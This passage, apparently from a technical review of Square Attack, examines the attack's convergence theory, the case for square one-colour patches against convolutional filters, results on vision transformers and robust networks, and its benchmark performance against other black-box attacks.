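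The ReLU activation is a more serious problem. It returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The three networks in the main ImageNet comparison (Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN) all use ReLU, and Andriushchenko and colleagues do not include it in their examples of smooth activations. When a step crosses a kink caused by this jump, the loss can be higher than the slope before the kink predicts, however short the step.

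A small example shows that the theorem is false without smoothness. Let the loss depend on two pixel values:

$$g(x_1,x_2)=3|x_1-x_2|-x_1-x_2 .$$

A ReLU network can compute this loss, because $|z|$ is the sum of ReLU at $z$ and ReLU at $-z$. The two values start equal, and the search changes one at a time by $+t$ or $-t$, which is the independent-sign update with $h=1$. Raising one value adds $3t$ to the loss through the first term and subtracts $t$ through the others, so the loss rises by $2t$. Lowering one value raises the loss by $4t$. The search therefore rejects both changes at any step length. But raising both values by $t$ lowers the loss by $2t$, and this can be repeated without limit. Arbitrarily close to the starting point, there are also points where the gradient has a length of about 4.5.

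An update that changes both values at once would get out of this valley, so the example doesn't show that Square Attack stalls on real networks.

Replacing ReLU with a softplus curve that follows it closely would make the network smooth, as the theorem requires, but the sharper the bend, the larger $L$ becomes. To stay within 0.01 of ReLU, the curve's slope must change about 69 times as fast at the bend as that of ordinary softplus, in every layer. The number of queries in the theorem grows in proportion to $L$.

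### Steps that stay the same size

The theorem requires steps that get shorter as the query limit rises. Square Attack changes each pixel value in the square by $2\epsilon$ before clipping at every query, whatever the query limit.

The proof of Proposition 2 still gives a bound for a constant step size $s$. Dividing its summed inequality by $T+1$ leaves

$$\min_{t=0,\dots,T}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\ \le\ \frac{2}{\tilde Cs}\cdot\frac{g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})}{T+1}+\frac{LCs}{\tilde C}.$$

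The first term goes to zero as the queries add up, provided the loss has a lower limit. The second doesn't depend on $T$ at all. With $s=\epsilon$ and the constants for independent signs, $C=4ch^2$ and $\tilde C=\sqrt2h^2/w^2$, it comes to

$$\frac{LCs}{\tilde C}=\frac{4ch^2\,\epsilon\,w^2}{\sqrt2\,h^2}\,L=2\sqrt2\,L\,c\,\epsilon\,w^2 .$$

This is a floor on what the theorem can promise. However many queries the attack spends, the bound never goes below it.

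Other analyses of gradient-free search have such floors too. Bergou and colleagues recall that in direct search, which tries directions from a fixed set, the gradient is at most a constant times the step size when a step fails. Roith and colleagues bound the smallest squared gradient of gradient descent with slightly wrong gradients. With a constant step size $\tau$ and $K$ steps, their bound is of the order of $1/(K\tau)+\tau$, and the $\tau$ term remains however large $K$ is.

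The floor does not depend on the side length $h$. Smaller squares reduce the curvature term, but they also miss the theorem's worst-case gradient more often, and the two effects cancel. So the bound gives no reason to shrink the squares during the attack.

For a gradient spread evenly over the image, the answer changes. The overlap constant is then at least $\sqrt2\,h/w$, and the floor becomes

$$2\sqrt2\,L\,c\,\epsilon\,h\,w ,$$

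which falls in proportion to $h$. In this case, shrinking the square does what shrinking the step does in the theorem, and the analogy that Andriushchenko and colleagues draw with the step sizes of gradient methods holds. But the schedule ends at the same square size whatever the query limit, so the floor never goes to zero. The argument also requires the gradient to stay spread out at every image the search visits.

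Both floors are too high to tell us much. For a colour image 224 pixels wide and a budget of 0.05, the worst-case floor is about $21{,}300\,L$. Any two images within the budget are at most 38.8 apart in ℓ2 distance, so by smoothness their gradients differ by at most $38.8\,L$. If the gradient vanishes anywhere within the budget, it is therefore at most $38.8\,L$ everywhere within it, and the theorem's guarantee already holds before the attack starts. The floor for a spread-out gradient is also above $38.8\,L$, at about $4{,}750\,L$ with 50-pixel squares and $285\,L$ with 3-pixel squares. The closer count for symmetric updates halves all these floors, but they remain above $38.8\,L$.

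The first update can be almost half as large as the whole perturbation. A square 50 pixels wide changes up to 7,500 values by 0.1 each, which gives an ℓ2 size of up to 8.7, compared with 19.4 for the whole perturbation. The proof estimates the effect of this update from the slope of the loss at its starting point, as if the loss were nearly linear over that distance. An update with a square 3 pixels wide has a size of at most 0.52, so the estimate suits the end of a long run better than the beginning. On the ordinary ImageNet networks, most attacks finish long before the squares get that small.

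*On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm* shows a way to avoid the floor. Its method first probes the loss a short distance along the random direction, then takes a step proportional to the measured slope divided by $L$. The probe shrinks by a constant factor each time, and the error per step is proportional to the square of the probe's length, so the total error stays finite. A version for Square Attack would need to know $L$ and replace the full-budget squares with small changes.

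### What the authors claim for it

Andriushchenko and colleagues are careful to claim guarantees only for a variant of their method, and they describe the theory as a high-level justification of the design.

The Square Attack paper also justifies its choice of variant with the ResNet-50 ablation, where that variant already beat the strongest earlier attack on failure rate and median queries.

The ablation overstates the theorem's coverage by labelling this row as the method with the convergence guarantee. The row and the theorem share little beyond the distribution of the signs. The run used a ReLU network, clipped every image, started from stripes and kept its changes at $2\epsilon$ throughout, so its speed is no evidence for the theorem. In the ablation, the update that violates the overlap condition needed fewer than half as many queries on average as the one that meets it, so meeting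 the condition evidently isn't what makes an update fast.

### Later proofs

No later publication appears to prove a convergence rate for the clipped search or for one-colour squares. The closest is *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022), which applies random search with rectangles to object detectors. For $Q$ queries it states a rate of order $1/\sqrt Q$, with a step size of $1/(L+\sigma\sqrt{QL})$, where $\sigma$ is a constant. The step again has to shrink as the query limit grows. The rate improves to $1/\sqrt{QP}$ if each query changes $P$ positions at once, although the paper concludes that the number of queries still matters more than the number of positions. Wang found no such gain from painting several squares per query in an experiment on ImageNet classifiers.

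Roith and colleagues classify Square Attack as a (1+1) evolution strategy, a method that makes one random variation of the current point and keeps the better of the two. Their convergence proofs cover two other methods, which combine many random samples in each step. The proofs assume a smooth loss, no limit on the change to the input and infinitely many samples per step. They call the extension to a finite number of samples challenging and leave it open.

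*Blind Random Search with Noisy Loss Measurements* (2026) proves a much stronger result for another accept-if-better search. With probability 1, that search gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and stays there, even if every loss measurement is noisy. The proof requires proposals to keep landing near the best point, wherever the search currently is. Square Attack's small squares can't meet this requirement because each proposal changes the current image only inside one square. Drawing independent signs over the whole image would meet it in principle, but each proposal would have a probability of only $2^{-150{,}528}$ of hitting the best corner.

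Among these later works, only *Contract And Conquer* (2026) guarantees finding an adversarial example under a per-pixel limit, and it uses a different kind of attack. It trains a surrogate model on the target's outputs, attacks the surrogate using its gradients, and tries the result on the target. If that fails, it trains the surrogate again and repeats. The attack is guaranteed to succeed within a limited number of rounds, provided that the surrogate has bounded gradients and classifies the images tried so far with a clear margin, and that the gradient attack on the surrogate always succeeds.

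Judging from these conditions, the argument is probably that if the surrogate's scores can't change quickly, each failed image rules out a small region around it, and only so many such regions fit within the budget. That number may be enormous for a large image. But the conditions concern a model that the attacker builds and can inspect, whereas Proposition 2's assumptions concern the target's own loss, and an attacker who sees only scores can't check them.

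## Why square patches should move convolutional networks

The convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer squares to other shapes, and the one-colour update does not satisfy the theorem's overlap condition. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore justify both choices separately, with arguments they offer as intuition. They base the argument for squares on the first layer of a convolutional network, and the argument for one colour per channel on the pattern of the gradient.

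### Covering a whole filter

Because convolution is linear, the change in a first-layer output depends only on the update and the filter. For a greyscale image and a filter $s$ pixels wide with weights $w_{ij}$, the change at one position is

$$z=\sum_{i,j=1}^{s}\delta_{ij}\,w_{ij},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the change to the pixel under weight $w_{ij}$. If no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, then

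$$|z|\le\epsilon\sum_{\text{changed pixels}}|w_{ij}| .$$

The attacker doesn't know the weights, but whatever they are, this limit is highest when the update covers every pixel under the filter, because the weight of an unchanged pixel drops out of the sum. If all nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter are 1, the limit is $9\epsilon$ for a fully covered position, $6\epsilon$ for a strip two pixels wide and $\epsilon$ for a single pixel. An update that scatters its changes over 5% of the image has about a two in a trillion chance of covering all nine pixels at a given position.

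Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that a good update should contain as many filter positions as possible. A rectangle of $a$ by $b$ pixels contains $(a-s+1)(b-s+1)$ of them. With 36 pixels to change and a 3 by 3 filter, the options are:

| Shape | Filter positions inside |
|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| 4 × 9 | 2 × 7 = 14 |
| 3 × 12 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 |

Proposition 3 in Andriushchenko and colleagues covers every shape made of whole pixels, including L-shapes and separate pieces. For any $k\ge s^2$ and a filter at least 2 pixels wide, the largest number of positions that $k$ pixels can contain is

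$$N^*=(a-s+1)(b-s+1)+(r-s+1)^+,$$

with $a=\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$, $b=\lfloor k/a\rfloor$ and $r=k-ab$. The brackets mean rounding down, and the plus sign turns a negative number into zero. The formula describes the largest near-square of $a$ by $b$ pixels, with the $r$ leftover pixels in a row along its longer side. For 36 pixels it gives 16. For 40 pixels, the four left over add two positions, so it gives 18. If $k$ is a square number, the best shape is exactly a square.

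### The proof and its missing step

The published proof builds the shape pixel by pixel. It starts with an $s$ by $s$ square, which contains one filter position, and always adds the next pixels where the fewest are needed to create new positions. For a 3 by 3 filter, 9 pixels contain one position and 12 pixels, arranged as a 3 by 4 rectangle, contain two. Lengthening the rectangle to 3 by 6 gives four positions with 18 pixels, but widening it to 4 by 4 gives four with 16. Adding along the longer side is always better, so the shape stays close to a square.

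The proof is incomplete because it shows only that each addition is the best one for the current shape. Such a greedy rule can fail. To pay 30 cents with coins of 25, 10 and 1, taking the largest coin that fits each time uses six coins, although three 10s would do. The proof would also have to show that no shape that is worse at 12 pixels becomes better than the near-square as more pixels are added.

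The result is nevertheless true, and the missing step has a short proof. Mark the top-left pixel of every filter position inside the shape. The shape must contain each marked pixel and everything up to $s-1$ pixels to its right and below it. Now push the marks in each column to the top, and then the marks in each row to the left. The number of marks stays the same. The number of pixels they require can't rise, because spread-out marks in a column never need fewer pixels than the same marks packed together. The marks end up as a staircase with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and $N$ marks in this form require exactly

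$$N+(s-1)(m+n)+(s-1)^2$$

pixels. A staircase of this size holds at most $mn$ marks, so the requirement is lowest when $m+n$ is as small as $mn\ge N$ allows, which means a nearly square box. For a 3 by 3 filter, 16 positions require $16+2\times8+4=36$ pixels and 17 positions require $17+2\times9+4=39$. No arrangement of 36 pixels can therefore contain more than 16. The same count gives the published formula for every $k$.

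### How much the count favours squares

At the sizes the attack uses early on, a square contains only slightly more filter positions than a moderately long rectangle of the same area. A 50 by 50 square contains 2,304 positions of a 3 by 3 filter, and a 25 by 100 rectangle contains 2,254, or 2% fewer. For the 7 by 7 filters in the first layer of a ResNet-50, the counts are 1,936 and 1,786, a difference of 8%.

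The count also can't explain why rectangles were slower than squares in the ablation. Andriushchenko and colleagues read this result as support for Proposition 3, but they drew the rectangles' sides at random, so only the average area matched the square's. Ignoring rounding, the average number of filter positions in these rectangles is within roughly 2% of the number in the 50-pixel square for either filter width, because a few very large rectangles make up for the many thin ones.

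Covering more positions doesn't always help, either. Proposition 3 compares shapes of the same area, but an ℓ∞ limit doesn't fix the area, and repainting the whole image would cover every position. Of the ten initial fractions that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried on the ResNet-50, 0.05 worked best, although larger fractions give squares that contain more positions. When Wang painted up to 16 squares per query, the attack also covered more positions at each step, but it needed more queries on all three networks. So as the update grows, covering another position must help less or repainting good pixels must do more harm, and the filter argument includes neither effect.

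The argument stops applying late in a run. After 4,000 queries on a 224-pixel image, the squares are at most 6 pixels wide, too small to cover a 7-pixel filter. This matters mainly for robust networks.

### What the limit leaves out

The filter argument begins with the largest possible change in any first-layer output. A patch needs to cover only one whole filter position to reach this limit, so the limit is the same for the 3 by 12 strip in the table and the 6 by 6 square. Andriushchenko and colleagues give no derivation for the further step of counting covered positions. That step is reasonable if the attacker wants to disturb many outputs and doesn't know which ones matter. But then the relevant quantity is the total effect on the first layer, which depends on the filter as well as the shape.

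The limit is also an upper bound that is reached only if each changed pixel increases where its weight is positive and decreases where its weight is negative. A one-colour patch moves all pixels the same way, so at a fully covered position it changes the output by $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of the sum of the weights. This change equals the upper bound for a filter that averages its pixels, but it is zero for a filter whose weights sum to zero.

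Filters that detect edges are of this kind. The 3 by 3 vertical-edge filter, with its columns of −1, 0 and +1, has a ceiling of $6\epsilon$. Its output changes only at the left and right borders of a one-colour patch, by up to $3\epsilon$. The table gives the number of affected outputs for the four shapes described earlier, standing upright.

| Shape (rows × columns) | Positions fully covered | Outputs changed |
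|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 9 × 4 | 14 | 44 |
| 12 × 3 | 10 | 56 |
| 18 × 2 | 0 | 80 |

For this filter the ranking is reversed, and the strip that covers no whole filter position changes the most outputs. Laid on its side, the strip changes only 16 outputs, so the result depends on its direction. The attacker doesn't know which direction works better, but averaged over both, the strip still changes more outputs than the square, 48 compared with 32.

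The objection is weaker at the start of the attack, when the image has vertical stripes. Columns two pixels apart have opposite signs half the time, so the stripes alone push this filter to its maximum of $6\epsilon$ at about half of all positions. A one-colour square removes that response wherever it lands, so it changes the filter's output a great deal by erasing a strong pattern. Once it accounts for signs, the filter argument supports the striped start at least as well as it supports the squares.

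In colour images, weights can also cancel across channels. If a filter adds the red values under it and subtracts the green ones, a patch that lightens all channels equally leaves its output unchanged, while a patch that raises red and lowers green changes it by the full $18\epsilon$. This may partly explain why the attack slows down when all channels share one sign.

### The argument for one colour

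The argument for a shared sign depends on the overlap between the update and the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues start from an earlier observation that gradients of image classifiers are often roughly constant over small areas. To simplify, they assume that the image divides into $h \times h$ pixel blocks, that the gradient $v$ keeps one sign within each block, and that the update always covers exactly one block.

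In a one-colour update, every pixel then pulls the loss in the same direction and the contributions add up. With $V$ for the part of the gradient in the chosen block, and $\|V\|_1$ for the sum of its absolute slopes, the average overlap on a greyscale image is

$$\mathbb{E}|\langle\delta^{\text{single}},v\rangle|=2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|V\|_1=\frac{2\epsilon h^2}{w^2}\,\|v\|_1 .$$

With independent signs, most contributions cancel, and Khintchine's inequality places the average overlap between two multiples of the ordinary length:

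$$\sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|V\|_2\ \le\ \mathbb{E}|\langle\delta^{\text{multiple}},v\rangle|\ \le\ 2\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|V\|_2 .$$

The difference is largest when all slopes in the block are equally steep. Suppose each slope is 1 and $h=50$. The one-colour update changes 2,500 pixels by $2\epsilon$ in the same direction, so its overlap is $5{,}000\epsilon$. With 2,500 independent random signs, the numbers of pluses and minuses differ by about 40 on average, so the overlap is about $80\epsilon$. The one-colour overlap is therefore about 63 times as large. This ratio is about $1.25h$, so it falls to 23 for squares 18 pixels wide and to less than 4 for squares 3 pixels wide.

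Square Attack can place a square anywhere, so a square may cover parts of several blocks. If the blocks have random signs and a 50-pixel square is offset from them by 25 pixels in both directions, it covers a quarter of each of four blocks. Its average overlap drops from $5{,}000\epsilon$ to $1{,}875\epsilon$, which is still 23 times the average for independent signs.

The convergence theorem's query count falls with the square of the overlap, so under the block assumption a shared sign would cut the number of queries for 50-pixel squares by a factor of nearly 4,000. In the ablation, a shared sign cut the average number of queries for squares by a factor of only 2.1.

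Therefore, either the assumption of a constant sign is badly wrong for this network at that scale, or the overlap is a poor guide to the number of queries. A very slight imbalance between the signs would account for a factor of about two. If 1,290 of the 2,500 slopes in a block (51.6%, instead of the assumed 100%) had one sign and the rest had the other, all equally steep, a one-colour square would have an overlap of $160\epsilon$, twice the figure for independent signs.

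But the overlap describes only small steps, and the gradient at the current image may predict little about the effect of a 50-pixel square. The ablation's queries also mix square sizes, and the predicted advantage differs for each size. Measuring how often neighbouring slopes on the ResNet-50 agree in sign would separate these explanations, but Andriushchenko and colleagues infer the pattern from earlier work rather than measuring it on their networks.

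One of the ablation's results does fit the gradient argument well. A shared sign should help only if neighbouring pixels share it, because slopes in distant parts of the image have unrelated signs. Sharing a sign among scattered pixels reduced the average number of queries by a factor of only 1.2.

The gradient argument can't explain the largest effect in the ablation. Grouping the changed pixels into a square cut the average number of queries by more than half, even when each pixel had its own random sign. With independent signs, the update's overlap with the gradient depends only on how much of the squared gradient lies under the changed pixels, and 2,500 scattered pixels cover as much of it on average as a square of the same area. Grouping would therefore not help if the loss were linear.

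The filter argument works better here. Both updates put the same total energy into the first layer, but the square concentrates it in about a twentieth as many outputs. Where the square covers the whole filter, the output typically changes about 4.5 times as much as it does under scattered pixels. A ReLU network may react more strongly to a few large changes than to many small ones, since only a large change is likely to switch a unit from off to on. That is a guess about the later layers, which neither argument covers.

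### Networks with gaps in their filters

If the filters matter, changing them should change which updates work. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the attack on three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. A 3 by 3 filter with a dilation of 2 reads every second pixel, so its nine weights spread over a 5 by 5 area. They used a budget of 0.05, as in the main ImageNet comparison.

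| Network | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRN-A-50 | 0.0% | 86 | 12 |
| DRN-C-42 | 0.0% | 57 | 7 |
| DRN-D-38 | 0.0% | 48 | 6 |

These numbers are close to the ResNet-50's average of 73 and median of 11. Andriushchenko and colleagues rightly conclude that the attack also works on less standard convolutional architectures. But the result doesn't test the filter argument, because these networks use dilation only in their later layers. They begin with ordinary filters, so Proposition 3 applies to their first layer too.

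If the first layer had dilated filters, a square would no longer be the best shape by this count. A 6 by 6 square contains only four positions of a 3 by 3 filter with a dilation of 2, while the best arrangement of 36 pixels, a grid that takes every second pixel of an 11 by 11 area, contains 16. Comparing the two shapes on such a network would be a sharp test of the theory, because the grid should do better under the filter argument but worse under the gradient argument. If neighbouring slopes agree, the gaps in the grid make it reach across more boundaries between blocks than a compact square does.

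### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no sliding filter. As *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes, it cuts the image into separate patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels and turns each one into a list of numbers with a linear projection. It adds information about each patch's place in the image, and layers of self-attention then let every patch draw on all the others.

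The projection has the same form as a convolution whose filter is $P$ pixels wide and moves $P$ pixels at a time. With the common patch size of 16, the filter has 196 positions on a fixed grid in a 224-pixel image, compared with 43,681 if it moved one pixel at a time. A square covers the whole filter at one of these positions only if it contains a whole patch. A 50-pixel square contains four to nine patches, nearly five on average. A 25-pixel square contains a whole patch about 39% of the time, and a square 13 pixels wide or smaller never does. Under the published schedule, the squares shrink to 13 pixels after 1,000 queries. If the attack needed to cover whole filters, it should become much less effective on such networks after the first few hundred queries.

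Comparisons seem at first to show that transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) tested Bandits, an attack that also relies on neighbouring pixels having similar slopes. On 100 images, with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and at most 10,000 queries, Bandits succeeded on 94% against a ResNet-50, with an average of 743 queries. It succeeded on 91% against a transformer with 16-pixel patches, with an average of 1,307 queries, and on 81% against a larger transformer, with an average of 2,558.

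Benz and colleagues also trained three small networks to tell a vertical black stripe from a horizontal one. The perturbation that fooled the convolutional network repeated stripes over the whole image. The one that fooled the transformer consisted of square patches, probably because the network cuts its input into squares. This suggests that square perturbations also work against transformers, provided they line up with the network's grid. The task had only two images, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

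Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, ran Square Attack on seven transformers and three convolutional networks. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten networks classified correctly, and allowed 300 queries. They then tested each network on the adversarial examples made against the others. Examples made against transformers fooled the convolutional networks much more often than the reverse. The researchers suggest that the perturbations mainly disturb local features, to which transformers are less sensitive.

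Another explanation is that stripes and squares damage convolutional networks regardless of which model the attack targeted, since the attack's striped starting pattern alone fools some of them. Examples made against transformers may also be stronger if the search needed more steps to produce them.

### Architecture or training

The transformers in these comparisons were also trained differently. In Benz and colleagues' comparison, the transformers that used the most data were pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than standard ImageNet, while the ordinary ResNets were trained only on the standard set. Benz and colleagues warn that such factors are nearly impossible to exclude with publicly available models.

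In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size, with a budget of 4/255. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-50 had 26.41% robust accuracy and DeiT-S had 35.50%. Replacing the ResNet's ReLU activations with GELU, the smooth activation function that transformers use, raised its robust accuracy to 35.51%. Training DeiT-S with the usual recipe for convolutional networks lowered its accuracy under a strong gradient attack from 40.3% to 31.9%.

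Because three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, the agreement between 35.51% and 35.50% doesn't show that squares affect both networks equally.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues used an attack that pastes four textured patches over at most 10% of the image, with no limit on how much the covered pixels change. Without adversarial training, the ResNet-50 classified 19.7% of the images correctly and DeiT-S classified 47.7%. When they trained the ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, its accuracy under the attack rose to 49.1%.

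So changing the training images removed most of a weakness to local changes that had looked like a property of convolution. This result may not apply directly to Square Attack, which tints its squares instead of replacing them. But it raises the possibility that squares work well on ordinary convolutional networks partly because those networks weren't trained on images with foreign patches.

The best numbers for Square Attack alone come from Oe and colleagues, who tested 19 ImageNet networks, including transformers and convolutional networks that the same team had trained to resist attacks. The table lists the share of 5,000 images that each network misclassified after Square Attack with a budget of 4/255. Images that a network misclassified before the attack count equally in both columns, so they don't affect the increase from 100 to 1,000 queries.

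| Network | Type | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Transformer | 30.10% | 35.30% | 5.20 points |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 29.76% | 34.50% | 4.74 points |
| ViT-B | Transformer | 26.40% | 30.38% | 3.98 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 26.20% | 30.14% | 3.94 points |

Transformers and convolutional networks of similar size are almost equally vulnerable here. The two larger networks differ by 12 images in 5,000 after 1,000 queries. Another team's ResNet-50, also trained to resist attacks, loses more, with a share of 46.70% and an increase of 6.28 points. A network's size and training seem to matter more than whether it uses convolution or attention.

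However, all four networks in the table begin with a few ordinary convolutions, which replace the patch projection in the transformers. The result is therefore evidence that the attack doesn't depend on convolution in the later layers, but it leaves open whether the attack needs ordinary convolution in the first layer.

Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, and a ConvNeXt-B from the same team both begin by cutting the image into separate 4-pixel blocks, so neither has a sliding filter in its first layer. They were also about equally vulnerable, with shares of 26.06% and 25.88% after 100 queries of Square Attack. However, even the smaller squares can easily cover a 4-pixel block. Oe and colleagues did not include the harder case, a pure 16-pixel transformer under a long attack.

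If the patch grid mattered, an attack with squares on a fixed grid might also gain more on transformers than on convolutional networks. Oe and colleagues tested one, the Parsimonious attack. It tiles the image with equal squares, flips their signs, and then refines the tiling. With 1,000 queries, it beat Square Attack by 0.64 points on both ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B. Both networks have convolutional first layers, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of 16-pixel patches. It does show that placing squares freely, which Andriushchenko and colleagues consider an advantage, isn't clearly better on robust networks with this query limit.

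### Areas that follow the picture

The filter argument implies that a near-square should do better than any other shape of the same area. Superpixel Attack, by Oe and colleagues, deliberately uses superpixels with ragged outlines, which contain fewer filter positions than a square would, but it beat Square Attack on all 19 networks at 1,000 queries.

The attack first divides the picture into up to 4 superpixels, then into up to 16, 64 and 256, and each query changes one colour channel of one superpixel. Trying every channel of every superpixel once takes up to 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries at the four stages, so an attack with 1,000 queries ends during the last stage. Superpixels at that stage average about 196 pixels, the area of a 14×14 square.

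Size may explain part of the gain. Square Attack's published schedule, scaled to 1,000 queries, would reach 3-pixel squares by query 800. Yatsura and colleagues found that a schedule with larger squares worked better on robust ImageNet networks in short runs. An attack that never makes its areas small may therefore do better within 1,000 queries, whatever their shape.

The gradient argument suggests why the shape could help too. If the gradient keeps its sign across a patch of sky and changes sign at the edge of a roof, an area that stops at the roof will overlap with the gradient more strongly than a square that straddles the edge. That would fit Oe and colleagues' finding that areas work better when their colours vary little. But they didn't compare superpixels with the gradients, so the link is untested.

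The measure of colour variation also complicates the finding, because it falls as an area grows even if the colours are just as mixed. For an area of $|s|$ pixels, it divides the square root of the summed squared colour differences by $|s|$, so an area whose colours have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ scores $\sigma/\sqrt{|s|}$. The superpixel algorithm doesn't always return the number requested, so the divisions compared may have differed in average size. Some of the apparent benefit of uniform colour could then come from larger areas.

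At 1,000 queries, Superpixel Attack leads Square Attack by 3.5 points on the robust ResNet-50 from above, 2.3 on ConvNeXt-B and 2.2 on ViT-B. The lead is about the same on the last two, a convolutional network and a transformer from the same team, which suggests that the benefit of superpixel areas doesn't depend on convolution in the later layers either.

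## What the complete attack achieves and where it does badly

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack with five earlier score-based attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Two of these are evolutionary attacks that recolour fixed tiles, one with continuous values and the other with only $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. Each cell of the table gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries.

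| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | not reported | not reported |
| Evolutionary, continuous | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Evolutionary, $\pm\epsilon$ only | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
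| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

SignHunter, which comes closest to Square Attack on average queries, needs 2.4, 1.8 and 3.1 times as many on the three networks. Square Attack does worse on only one figure, the median on Inception v3, where it needs 24 queries and the second evolutionary attack needs 20. But the evolutionary attack fails on 2.3% of the images. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages on Inception v3 are about 230 for Square Attack, 570 for SignHunter and 640 for the evolutionary attack.

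Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits and SignHunter themselves and copied the other three rows from the original papers, which may have used different images. While running the code, they found a bug in Bandits. These networks take standardised images as input, with each colour channel shifted and rescaled, but the Bandits code skipped that step when it selected the correctly classified images to attack. Fixing this lowered Bandits' failure rate on VGG-16-BN from 8.4% to 2.0%.

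Square Attack's lead is also large when few queries are allowed. On Inception v3, its success rate is more than 10 percentage points above every competing attack's at limits between 100 and 1,000 queries.

Yatsura and colleagues' learned schedules and Oe and colleagues' superpixels have since improved on the published attack's results, mostly in short runs.

With a budget of 4/255, less than a third of the usual one, the attack needs many more queries.

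| Network | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16-BN | 0.5% | 424 | 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3% | 652 | 213 |
| Inception v3 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |

The average query counts are 5 to 14 times those at 0.05. The attack still succeeds on nearly every image for two of the networks, but it fails on about one image in 19 for Inception v3. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test any other attack at this budget, so the size of Square Attack's lead there is unknown.

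### Reaching a chosen wrong class

For a targeted attack with target class $t$, the obvious loss is the margin with the roles reversed, the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score:

$$L(\hat{x},t)=\max_{k\neq t}s_k-s_t .$$

Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid it because they suspect that successive squares partly cancel each other, especially on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. They use the cross-entropy loss instead,

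$$L(\hat{x},t)=-s_t+\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k},$$

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the target. Every class contributes to the sum, so a rival that moves up counts against a square even if it is not in the lead.

An invented example with "dog" as the target shows the difference.

| Image | Cat | Fox | Dog | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
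| Start | 4.00 | 3.90 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| After one square | 3.50 | 3.95 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 3.47 |
| After a second square | 3.90 | 3.85 | 1.00 | 2.90 | 3.60 |

The first square lowers the score for "cat" by half a point, and the second raises it by most of that amount. The margin loss falls both times, so the search keeps both squares and ends up almost where it began. With cross-entropy, the search keeps the first square and rejects the second.

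How well the remedy works depends on the scale of the scores. If the classifier multiplied all its scores by 10, the largest term would dominate the sum, so cross-entropy would behave almost like the margin loss and would also accept the second square. Untargeted attacks that use the margin loss do not have this weakness.

The test used Inception v3, a budget of 0.05, a limit of 100,000 queries and a randomly chosen target for each of 1,000 images.

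| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |
| SignHunter | 1.1% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| Evolutionary, continuous | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

In targeted attacks under an ℓ∞ limit, Square Attack succeeds on every test image and needs about 1.5 times fewer queries on average than the next best attack. It still needs 23 times as many queries as the untargeted version on the same network. The SignHunter results come from only 100 images, and those for the other competing attacks come from an earlier paper. Under an ℓ2 limit, the targeted version fails on a third of the images.

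### Networks whose gradients mislead

Random search is a useful check for gradient masking because it compares losses at points that are far apart. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, and a finite-difference probe of 0.001 nearly always returns the same scores. With a budget of 0.05, a square can change a pixel from 0.37 to 0.47 if its original value was 0.42. The defence rounds these values to 0.4 and 0.5, so the scores change, and the search can use them to check whether the change helped.

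The search needs scores that change when the image changes. If a very confident classifier returns only rounded probabilities, with 1.0000 for the correct class and 0.0000 for all others, every proposal gets the same score as the current image, so the search rejects it. Researchers testing their own defence can avoid this by using the raw scores.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the ℓ∞ attack on two adversarially trained MNIST networks that were already public benchmarks. Other researchers had attacked these networks with full access to the weights and no limit on computation. With a perturbation limit of 0.3, Square Attack ran 50 times per image, using up to 20,000 queries each time, so a resistant image took a million queries.

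| Network | Best earlier attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 88.13% | 88.25% |
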